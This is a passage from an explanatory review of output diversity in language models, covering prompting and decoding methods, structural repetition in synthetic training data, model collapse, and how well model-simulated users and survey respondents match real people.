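The plot ratings are the most direct evidence here that a prompt can change structure. Asking for a plain list raised embedding diversity but hardly changed the ratings. The contrast is even larger for DeepSeek-R1, the only model whose stories people rated. Its embedding diversity rose from 24.8 for single stories to 41.8 for lists and 49.0 for lists with probabilities. However, the embedding scores come from continuations of existing stories, while the ratings are of stories on topics such as a bear. The ratings also cover at most 30 pairs for each kind of request.

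Quality fell slightly on average. A variant that asks the model to reason first scored 38.2 for diversity and 57.4 for quality. Another, which asks for further batches in the same conversation, scored 36.0 for diversity and 59.0 for quality, so it kept almost all of the original quality.

Later comparisons cast doubt on how much the probabilities add. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model covered. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain list covered 92.8 percent and a list with probabilities covered 87.2 percent. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent. These questions have short answers, so the result may not apply to plots.

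The loss in quality can also be larger. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling reduced the judged quality of GPT-5-nano's answers from 90.6 to 83.2 and of GPT-5.4's from 89.7 to 85.2. In the paper's own method, a separately trained model writes several primers for each prompt, and the main model answers from those primers. This method gave less variety than verbalized sampling but better quality than direct prompting on all four models tested. Combining the two methods gave the best results on measures that count both variety and quality.

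### Planning with random choices

A list can become repetitive as it grows, and separate lists may contain the same five plots. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, avoid this by making random choices before the model writes:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting, main character and point of view.
2. For the first decision, it lists several distinct options, and a random-number generator picks one with equal probability.
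3. It lists options for the next decision in light of the earlier choices, and the generator picks again.
4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans. The generator picks one, and the model writes the answer from it.

Ordinary planning still depends on the model's probabilities, so a model that gives one plot a high probability will often choose it when planning. With this method, the model only has to list alternatives and follow the chosen ones. Four decisions with five options each give 625 combinations, or 9.3 bits of randomness, compared with 0.47 bits for the earlier model that used one plot 90 percent of the time.

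Those bits add variety in plot only if the decisions concern the plot. If the generator chooses only the setting, the character's name and the object found, it could produce stories set in a lighthouse, an observatory and an archive, each with the same unsent message. To vary the plot, the options would have to include different conflicts, turning points and endings.

Geng and colleagues used the Vendi Score to compare the variety of answers each method produced, counting only answers whose quality exceeded 95 percent of the average for direct prompting. On open-ended chat requests, with 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, their method scored 7.1 times as high as direct prompting. It needed about 55 answers to match the variety of 256 from list prompts, and about a twentieth as many answers as verbalized sampling. Simple list prompts often beat the more elaborate earlier methods,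 perhaps because the researchers tuned the length of the lists and collected far more answers than previous studies.

For stories, they scored eight attributes separately and averaged the results. Premise and resolution are part of the plot, but setting, imagery, tone and point of view can vary without changing it. In one of their examples, only the new method produced second-person horror stories about a Singapore apartment. The second-person narration is a real difference, but the events could be the same.

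Random choices can also come from the model itself. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* prompts the model to write a random string and then derive its answer from it. This made choices such as coin flips less biased, and the company reports that it outperformed other approaches on a diversity benchmark. However, a string of arbitrary characters doesn't tell the model which parts of a story to change. Geng and colleagues tested a related method that supplies the random string from outside, and found that it needed nearly 38 times as many answers as their own method to reach the same variety.

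### Changing the training

A change in training could make variety the default, so users would not have to prompt for it in every request. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing training examples from more than one or two models. They also think the training objective has to change, because their two main versions of OLMo ended with similarly low diversity despite learning from different examples.

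One proposal is to reverse the KL divergence in the objective. Suppose the target distribution, p, has one plot 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. The usual form, KL(q‖p), averages over what the model, q, writes, so the penalty for always writing the first plot is only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The reverse, KL(p‖q), averages over the target, so the penalty is infinite if the model never writes the second plot. The reversed form therefore strongly penalizes dropping rare plots, but only plots that the target contains. If the target examples already share a plot, a model that matches them exactly will repeat it.

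Other proposals limit how far randomness may fall during training or reward a model for varied answers. Randomness in the choice of tokens is a poor target because nearly all of it changes only the wording. A better approach is the one Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues used in supportive conversations, which rewards changes of tactic. The equivalent for stories would be a reward for varied outlines and a quality check so that the model could not earn the reward with incoherent plots.

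## Training models on text that shares a structure

Developers now train many models partly on text written by other models, because suitable human text is scarce or expensive. If the synthetic text repeats one structure, the new model may learn that structure instead of the skill it was meant to learn. To test this, researchers make synthetic data more or less varied, train a model on each version and compare the results. In most of these experiments, the models trained on more varied data do better, but few of the experiments separate variety of structure from variety of topic and wording.

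### How a template becomes a shortcut

Suppose a company generates 10,000 conversations to train a model to handle customers who are about to cancel. The products, complaints and names all differ, but in every conversation the customer refuses two offers and then relents at the third turn, when the agent makes a good one. The model could learn that customers relent when an offer meets their complaint, or that they relent at the third turn. Both rules fit the data equally well, but the second is easier to learn because it only requires counting. Once the model predicts with near certainty that the customer will relent at the third turn, its error there is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what the customer wanted.

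The shortcut fails with real customers. If 30 percent of them relent at the third turn and the model gives this a probability of 99 percent, its average error is −0.3 log₂ 0.99 − 0.7 log₂ 0.01, or about 4.7 bits. A model that always predicted 30 percent would average 0.9 bits.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, produced a sentence-level shortcut of this kind. They built 21,606 training examples from facts such as a place and its country, and gave each type of fact its own grammatical template. They kept the wording neutral so that only the template indicated the type. After training, OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters completed 92 to 94 percent of the facts correctly in the usual template, but only 40 to 51 percent when the same facts appeared in a template from another subject area. Replacing key words with their antonyms barely changed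 accuracy in the usual template. The largest model depended on the template as much as the smallest.

These templates are surface form, and Shaib and colleagues tied each one perfectly to a type of fact, which seldom happens in real data. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often a repeated plot or order of moves would trigger it.

### Why filters can miss a shared structure

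Removing near-duplicates would not remove the structure that the customer conversations share. A conversation about a kettle and one about a phone contract share few phrases, so a filter based on wording keeps both. A filter based on embeddings may discard some of the kettle conversations, but the customer still relents at the third turn in all those that remain. Even if 5 percent of the conversations were exceptions, a filter that ignored the order of events would leave their share at about 5 percent.

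*Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) describes a typical filter for artificial clinic notes. Partly to reduce the reuse of templates, the filter removes exact copies, then any note with an embedding similarity of 0.90 or more to one already kept. This should catch notes that differ only in a name or a date, but two notes with the same outline and different illnesses could easily score below 0.90. A strict filter may also discard the one conversation about a kettle that takes an unusual course, because its wording is close to that of the others.

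Counting clusters of embeddings is also an unreliable way to measure diversity, because the result can depend on the minimum cluster size. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), with a minimum of five texts per cluster, simple repeated prompting produced two clusters by the 200th batch, while methods that kept changing the prompt produced 17 to 19. With a minimum of three, simple prompting produced more clusters than the paper's own method.

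Filters that score each text separately also miss patterns that are visible only across thousands of texts. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) formed groups of synthetic texts that had nearly the same average value when each text was scored separately. The groups' values differed much more when measured by training a model on each whole group. Choosing groups by this second score improved a small model's results on three text-generation tests by 16.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for choosing by individual scores. Most of that difference came from one reading test, SQuAD, where it disappeared when the groups were twice as large. The groups also differed in their mix of topics, so the experiment supports judging texts together but doesn't test the effect of shared structure.

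### Two experiments with math problems

The structure of a math problem is the sequence of steps in its solution. Changing the topic from apples to train tickets, and changing the numbers, can leave those steps the same.

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two sets of 100,000 problems, using example problems and personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. One set, DiverseReason, used many examples and few personas, so it had more patterns of reasoning. The other, DiversePersona, used few examples and many personas, so it had more topics and phrasings. The researchers then trained models on samples from each set and tested them on seven unfamiliar benchmarks. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same base model's accuracy after training on a much larger pool.

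| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Example problems | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Relative accuracy, 10,000 training problems | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| Relative accuracy, 50,000 training problems | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings, 10,000 problems | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Vendi Score of gradients, 10,000 problems | 63.2 | 51.9 |

With 10,000 problems, DiverseReason produced a better model than DiversePersona did with 50,000. Yet the embeddings rated DiversePersona as the more diverse set.

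The last row of the table is the researchers' own measure, G-Vendi. For each problem, a small model computes a gradient, which is the direction in which training on that problem would change the model's weights. Let l(z) be the model's error on problem z and ∇l(z) the gradient of that error. Training on z reduces the error on another problem, z′, by an amount roughly proportional to

∇l(z) · ∇l(z′)

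This product is large when the two gradients point the same way. A set of problems whose gradients point in many directions should therefore help with a wider range of new problems. G-Vendi is the Vendi Score of the gradients.

Across hundreds of training sets, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unfamiliar math benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi Score of embeddings. The advantage was smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.89 against 0.84). G-Vendi is computed from gradients, which respond to anything that affects the model's error, including difficulty and vocabulary, so it does not measure structure alone.

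Comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of structure either. Ten thousand examples cover more mathematics than a hundred, and a hundred might include hardly any probability or geometry. A model trained on DiversePersona may lack knowledge as well as variety of reasoning.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, reduced this problem by working within GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. To build seven datasets, they chose between 0.1 and 10 percent of its training problems as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write new problems with a similar structure to each seed. Each seed had 999 rewrites at 0.1 percent and nine at 10 percent, which kept the datasets about the same size. They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on each dataset.

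To measure diversity, they compared each dataset with a reference set containing one rewrite of every GSM8K problem. They first found the average distance from each new problem to its nearest reference problem. They then found the average distance when the new problems had to be matched with the whole reference set, so that no part of it went unused. The diversity score is

D = exp[−(matching distance − nearest distance) / κ]

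where κ is the average distance between reference problems. Suppose the reference set has two problems at a distance of 1, and both new problems are copies of the first. The nearest distance is 0, the matching distance is 0.5 and κ is 0.5 (counting each problem's zero distance to itself), so D is exp(−1), or 0.37. A set with a copy of each would score 1.

Diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with the trained models' accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. However, only the number of seeds varied, so any measure that rises steadily with it would also correlate strongly with accuracy. More importantly, more seeds gave better models even though every dataset had thousands of differently worded problems. Three standard clustering methods found no clear groups in the embeddings, so someone who checked the data by clustering could have missed the repetition. More seeds bring some new content along with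 new solution steps, but varying the number of seeds comes closer to testing structure than comparing personas does.

### When uniform text helps

A fixed structure is useful when the task has one. If a bank's telephone assistant must confirm the caller's identity before discussing an account, its training conversations should all follow that order.

Jung and colleagues found a milder version of this in mathematics. On test problems of the same kind as the training examples, the size of the training set mattered more than its diversity. Very low diversity still hurt performance, but above a certain level, more diversity did not reliably help. But on unfamiliar benchmarks, training on 10,000 diverse problems often worked better than training on 100,000 less diverse ones.

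Recasting ordinary web pages in a fixed format can also improve training. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had small models rewrite web pages as math problems, tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials. The team then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal parts rewritten and original text. Across the four formats, these models' average scores on 12 benchmarks ranged from 14.30 to 15.31, compared with 13.77 for the best collection of unaltered web text.

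The benefit depended on the test. With the best rewriting model, training on tables raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from training text that resembles the benchmarks' format. These formats also change layout and genre, so the results don't show whether uniform plots or arguments would help.

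The same study attributes differences between the rewriting models to "template collapse." Qwen 3 followed the math instructions closely, and 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 followed them less closely. Almost a quarter of its math problems contained no digits, and it made more arithmetic errors, but models trained on its text performed better.

| Rewriting model | Different openings in 10,000 math outputs | Average benchmark score, all four formats |
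|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 16.55 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 14.72 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 14.79 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 15.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 14.49 |

The top and bottom rows fit the explanation, but Falcon had the second-fewest openings and the second-best score. The rank correlation across the six models is about 0.49, which could easily be chance. SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting tasks, which may explain its success. Moreover, the first ten characters of a text reveal little about its structure.

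### Model collapse and the role of real data

Niklaus and colleagues also trained models on rewritten text alone. Scores were lower than with a mixture for all four formats, with drops ranging from 15.31 to 15.20 for math problems to 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials. They connect this to model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. As *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarizes it, models that train on the output of the previous generation gradually lose the original distribution and end up writing uniform and often meaningless text.

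Sampling alone can cause such a loss. If 1 percent of stories have a given plot, a random set of 100 stories has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. A model trained only on that set has no example of the plot, so later generations of models are unlikely to recover it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this outcome depends on discarding the earlier data. If developers keep the real stories and add synthetic ones, the rare plot remains in the training set.

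Later work broadly supports both points. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical setting, keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

Synthetic data can do harm even when it doesn't cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Results from large training runs are more favorable. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that, when the data budget was large, training on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on textbook-style synthetic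 text did notably worse in many subject areas.

Adding real data also dilutes a shared structure without removing it. If half of the customer conversations were real, and 30 percent of real customers relented at the third turn, the overall rate would still be 65 percent. A model that could recognize the synthetic conversations by their style might learn a separate rule for each half. Using several generators may help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on text from several sources generally predicted human writing better than those fine-tuned on text from one. But if the generators share plots, as the story studies suggest, using several could add more variety in style than in structure.

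### Dialogues with a planned structure

Some developers instead choose a different structure for each conversation before a model writes it. Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, did this for German consultations about sexually transmitted infections. They wanted to train a model to fill in a medical form from a conversation, and real consultations are too private to share. Their method has four steps:

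1. A program draws settings at random, including one of six discourse structures, a conversation style, a patient profile and descriptions of how the clinician and patient talk.
2. A language model fills in a form for an invented patient, marking topics that the conversation should leave out.
3. A planner puts the remaining topics in order, choosing from 15 categories.
4. Another model writes the conversation from the form, the settings and the plan.

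In 50,000 trial runs, the planner produced about 3,800 plans that differed in the number of topics or in the order of the first five. The finished conversations may vary less, because the writing model could treat the planned order as a guideline.

To measure the conversations themselves, Stolte and Fetzer converted every sentence into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each conversation. They then calculated the participation ratio, which shows how many equally strong directions the variation is spread over:

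participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. The ratio is the Hill number of order 2, calculated from shares of variance instead of shares of plots. For samples of 51 conversations, it was 23.3 with the full method and 9.2 for an earlier set made without the random settings and topic plan. Two collections of human medical dialogues had ratios of 24.3 and 18.3, though differences in language and length make that comparison rough. The average distance between conversations ranked the earlier set above the full method, at 0.089 and 0.076 respectively.

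Neither measure can detect a change in the order of sentences, because averaging their embeddings gives the same result in any order. A conversation that begins with symptoms could therefore score the same as one that ends with them. The higher participation ratio must come from what people said and how they said it.

In a small but encouraging test, an eight-billion-parameter model filled in 52.5 percent of the form correctly before training, 57.5 percent after training on the 51 earlier conversations, and 64.8 percent after training on 51 from the full method. The test used 28 conversations that people acted out from scripts produced by the full method, which favors the model trained on that method's conversations. The earlier conversations also used an older version of the form, and each model was trained only once.

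In *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning*, Zhu and Yang (2026) plan events instead of topics. A model playing the user receives a role, a goal and a problem, then simulates a series of actions using information from web searches. It talks to the assistant with these actions in its memory, so two users with the same kind of task have different histories. Average embedding similarity between dialogues was 0.827 with this method and 0.921 when the two models talked without assigned roles or planned actions. The method also greatly reduced topic overlap in conversations about travel expenses. Because the simpler version lacked both roles and planned actions, the comparison can't show which of them helped. Zhu and Yang built the dialogues to test models' reasoning and did not compare models trained on the two versions.

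None of these experiments varies structure alone, and none varies the number of plots or lines of argument across a training set of stories or essays. For the medical dialogues, a direct test would train two models on dialogues with the same forms, speakers and styles, using a fixed topic order for one model and a varied order for the other. Testing both models on real consultations would then show whether topic order matters.

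## Simulated users and survey populations compared with real ones

Language models increasingly stand in for people, for example by answering a questionnaire as a voter would or playing a customer so that developers can test a chatbot. To simulate a population, researchers give the model a different persona each time, such as a 62-year-old electrician in France who likes gardening. This should produce more variety than repeating one prompt, but only if the model acts on the differences between the personas.

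### Different personas, similar answers

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and occupation to hobbies and criminal record. They drew the attributes at random and removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant. As each persona, the models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans.

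They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and described the resulting cloud of points with three measures:

- Coverage is the share of people who have at least one persona in their neighborhood. A person's neighborhood extends as far as their k-th nearest fellow human.
- The Hopkins statistic is A / (A + B). A is the total distance from randomly chosen locations to the nearest persona, and B is the total distance from an equal number of personas to their nearest neighbors. It is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight clusters.
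- Local dimension estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. Doubling the radius of a neighborhood doubles the number of points in it if they lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a plane.

Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 8 on a single scale, and k is 1. Their neighborhoods extend 1, 1, 1 and 5 points. A thousand personas who all score 2.5 would fall within the neighborhoods of only the people at 2 and 3, for a coverage of 0.5.

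| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The human sample has a coverage of 1.00 because it is compared with itself. Qwen3-4B reached most human neighborhoods, but its answers varied in only half as many directions as people's. MiniMax's answers were highly varied but mostly unlike any person's. CoSER, a version of Llama trained to play literary characters, chose the middle option 83.7 percent of the time. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly raised any model's coverage. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety persona collapse.

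Part of the clustering may come from the personas, which set each of five personality traits to low, neutral or high, whereas people's traits vary continuously. A model that followed these personas perfectly could therefore produce 243 (3⁵) separate clusters of answers. A map of Qwen3-32B's answers for the profiles of 2,058 real people also shows separate clusters, though maps of this kind tend to exaggerate clustering.

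The models that followed the personas most closely also exaggerated them. In these models, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 standard deviations, so by this comparison the models exaggerate the difference two- to threefold. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists would call a difference of 2 huge, but that standard is too strict for personas that are extreme by design.

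In the moral dilemmas, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in answers. The models were prompted to judge as impartial observers, which may have reduced the persona's effect. The study also has no human answers for this task, and most of the models it tested are small, and none are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Self-introductions from a template

To find repeated openings, Xiao and colleagues took the first sentence of each self-introduction and replaced names and numbers with placeholders. After this replacement, 13.6 percent of Qwen3-4B's introductions had the same first sentence. The figure was 20.5 percent for CoSER-Llama-8B and between 1.3 and 7.5 percent for the other models.

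The skeleton of an opening is surface form and is a poor guide to the order of what follows. Only 2.9 percent of Llama 3.1's introductions shared its most common skeleton, yet the model covered eleven topics in a fixed order, including name, family, work, a hardship and its lesson, hobbies, beliefs and a closing recap. Qwen3-30B-A3B had about as many different openings as Llama, but it reordered or omitted topics to suit the persona.

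Xiao and colleagues did not count how often these two patterns occur, and they had no human introductions for comparison. People also tend to start introductions with their names. The models received each persona as a list of attributes, so a fixed order in the introductions may partly reflect the order of the list.

Much of the variety in the introductions came from differences among texts written for the same persona. The researchers compared seven features, such as length and emotional vocabulary, across the three introductions for each persona. Differences between personas accounted for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B's introductions, but only 17 percent in MiniMax's, which were the most varied by local dimension.

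### Clusters of behavior in real conversations

A questionnaire has fixed answers, but a simulated chatbot user has to decide what to ask, when to explain and how to react. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real users as follows:

1. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, and had a model summarize each user's goal.
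2. Each simulator received these goals and pursued them in conversations with an AI assistant.
3. Another model described how the user behaved in every real and simulated conversation. It covered requests, reactions, background information, style and the function of each turn, but left out the topic.
4. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings, and a program sorted them into 500 clusters.
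5. They compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

Let P be the real shares and Q the simulated ones. KL(P‖Q) rises when the simulator misses common human behaviors, KL(Q‖P) rises when it adds behaviors people rarely show, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence responds to both. If half of real users are terse and half are chatty, but a simulator is terse 10 percent of the time, KL(P‖Q) is 0.74 bits, KL(Q‖P) is 0.53 bits and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.15 bits. The scale depends on the base of the logarithm, so the study's figures are most informative when compared with its own baseline of real users.

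For that baseline, Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The divergence between the two sets of people was 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users in coding, with a divergence of 0.246, and its divergence in writing was 0.466. Only UserLM-8b came closer in writing, at 0.411, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

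The clusters appear to be meaningful. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The descriptions were also necessary, because when the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead, the shared topics hid the differences in behavior and all the simulators looked close to real users.

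In coding, Gemini failed to reproduce terse, businesslike messages and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. For most simulators, the two KL figures are nearly equal. The gap therefore comes both from simulators' narrower range of behavior and from their doing things that people rarely do. Many simulators also resemble one another, with a divergence below 0.10 in 30 percent of the comparisons between them.

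Mixing simulators helped slightly when they behaved differently. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding divergence from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5 was worse than using Gemma alone.

### Customers who make the task easy

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent serving them all. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people. Short turns made up 1.0 percent of its turns and 29.0 percent of people's. Simulators also tended to volunteer details early and rarely complained.

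The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest. A company that tested only with simulated customers could overestimate how well its agent performs. The human customers were paid role-players, and customers with their own money at stake might be even harder to serve.

As with the stories, a difference in average behavior is not a loss of variety. Measuring variety would require comparing customers within each group. For instance, every simulated customer might be polite half the time, while a few real customers are always polite and most never are.

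Simulated users can also differ from people in the order of their requests. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations by people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups were planning trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups were alike in whether they explored one subject in depth or several broadly.

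Telling a model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Sampling behaviors instead of personas

A persona may describe a nurse with two children but not how she asks for help with code. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) specifies the behavior directly. A model compares small groups of real conversations and lists ways users differ, such as whether they give commands or paste in an example. It then labels all 600 conversations in the collection with these behaviors.

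For each simulated user, a program chooses behaviors one at a time, with probabilities taken from the labeled conversations. Each choice depends on earlier ones if at least 10 real conversations match those earlier choices, so common combinations stay common and new ones remain possible. The simulator receives the chosen behaviors, often with a short quotation from a real user. *Gacha Decoding*, described earlier, also uses a program to make random choices, but gives every option an equal chance.

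The researchers tested the method on the 5,000 coding conversations used by Mehri and colleagues. Coverage here means the share of clusters with real users that also contain at least one simulated user. The table shows results for the shorter of two behavior lists, which had 84 entries.

| Simulator | Goal only | Goal and persona | Goal and sampled behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% |
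| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40% | 36% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% |

Personas lowered coverage for four of the five models, even though the researchers had selected 5,855 personas suited to coding. Sampled behaviors raised coverage for all five and reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence for GPT-5.5 from 0.52 to 0.31, still far above the 0.028 between two sets of real users in the earlier study. The list of behaviors and the test conversations both come from WildChat, so the method needs real conversations from the population it is meant to simulate.

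Another option is to train models on real conversations so that they can play the users. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained small models on 8,040 customer-service sessions, in some of which users left their contact details. In the test sessions, 51.2 percent of real users left their details. When general-purpose models without this training played the users, the figure ranged from 5.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.7 percent for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. For the trained seven-billion-parameter model, it was 50.5 percent.

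Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reproducing how a user's interest rose and fell and how the session ended. The model had a rate of 12.2 percent when it was trained only to imitate the users' messages. The kind of training evidently matters, since further training on literary characters reduced Llama's coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in the persona study.

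### Simulated survey respondents

When models simulate survey respondents, they often reproduce average answers better than the differences between people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little. It also cites a more favorable result, in which models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

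The problem remains even when models receive detailed information about individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews research on digital twins, which are models that receive extensive data about a particular person and answer as that person. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's answers and had an average correlation with them of only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the differences between people. Other research in the review found that twins reproduced average effects but provided little information about who differed from the average.

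Simulated averages for subgroups can also be wrong. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people and personas by age and education on a questionnaire with sections on computers and mobile devices. In the computer section, the personas' variance was 43 percent of people's between groups and 39 percent within groups. Among people aged 60 and over with no more than primary education, 86.3 percent gave the lowest answer to all seven questions, but no persona did. This group's average total was 7.48 for people and 14.63 for personas.

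A simulated population can match the real distribution of answers to every survey question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of a population supports both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half supports neither. A simulation that chose the two answers independently would get both percentages right, but half of its respondents would support one policy without the other, which nobody in the real population does.

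*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whole sets of answers from two surveys. Under the main settings, every language model covered the real respondents less well than a program that drew each answer independently, according to the percentages of people who gave it. Every model also did worse than a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that preserves the percentages and the correlations between answers. Both baselines had the advantage of using real survey data.

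Models' survey answers sometimes vary more than people's. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a comparison of 43 models on the American Community Survey in which the models' answers had higher entropy than people's. The extra variety is no improvement if the answers are close to random. The review also cites studies in which fine-tuning or persona prompts brought models' answers closer to people's.

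Open-ended answers need a different comparison because one answer can contain several ideas. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), model-written answers about how drone operators should handle personal data mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for human answers. The average embedding similarity was 0.535 among the models' answers and 0.347 among the human ones. Much of this gap may exist because the models' answers were longer and covered more themes. With ten equally common themes, two answers that each mentioned four at random would share at least one 93 percent of the time, while two answers that each mentioned one would match 10 percent of the time. The models' answers could therefore be more alike even if, taken together, they covered as many themes as the human answers.

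### When a thousand respondents are worth ten

An average from simulated respondents can look far more accurate than it is, because all of them may share the same error. Suppose a model tends to choose moderate answers whenever a question mentions immigration. Averaging a thousand of its answers reduces the effect of random differences between respondents, but it doesn't remove the shared tendency.

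Let each respondent's deviation from the true population average have variance σ², and let the deviations of any two respondents have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n answers is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

An average of m independent answers has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 1,000 respondents and r = 0.1, m is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. If about half the population would answer yes to a question, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent respondents. Increasing the sample to 10,000 would barely reduce this error, because m cannot exceed 1/r. If r were 0.01, the original 1,000 respondents would be equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

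*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for a model's repeated attempts at a problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judge models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44. Using several models adds information only to the extent that their errors differ.

The formula assumes that every respondent has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. Neither will be exactly true when some personas are more alike than others. The correlation r is also hard to estimate from a single survey question, because a shared error moves all the answers together and doesn't affect the differences between them. Estimating r requires many questions for which the human answers are already known.

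The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions or versions of the simulation, so it does not correct for a consistent bias. Suppose 1,000 simulated answers are independent (r = 0) but come from a model that overstates support by 5 percentage points. With support near 50 percent, the variance of the average is 2.5 squared points and the squared bias is 25, so the expected squared error is 27.5. An unbiased survey of about 91 people would have the same expected squared error, but the formula still gives 1,000.

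Human surveys have this problem too. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) uses a definition of effective sample size that accounts for bias. For a poll on the 2024 US presidential election, it finds that bias reduced the effective sample size by more than 99 percent in the largest states. A fair comparison would therefore use the errors of an actual human survey, not those of an ideal random sample.

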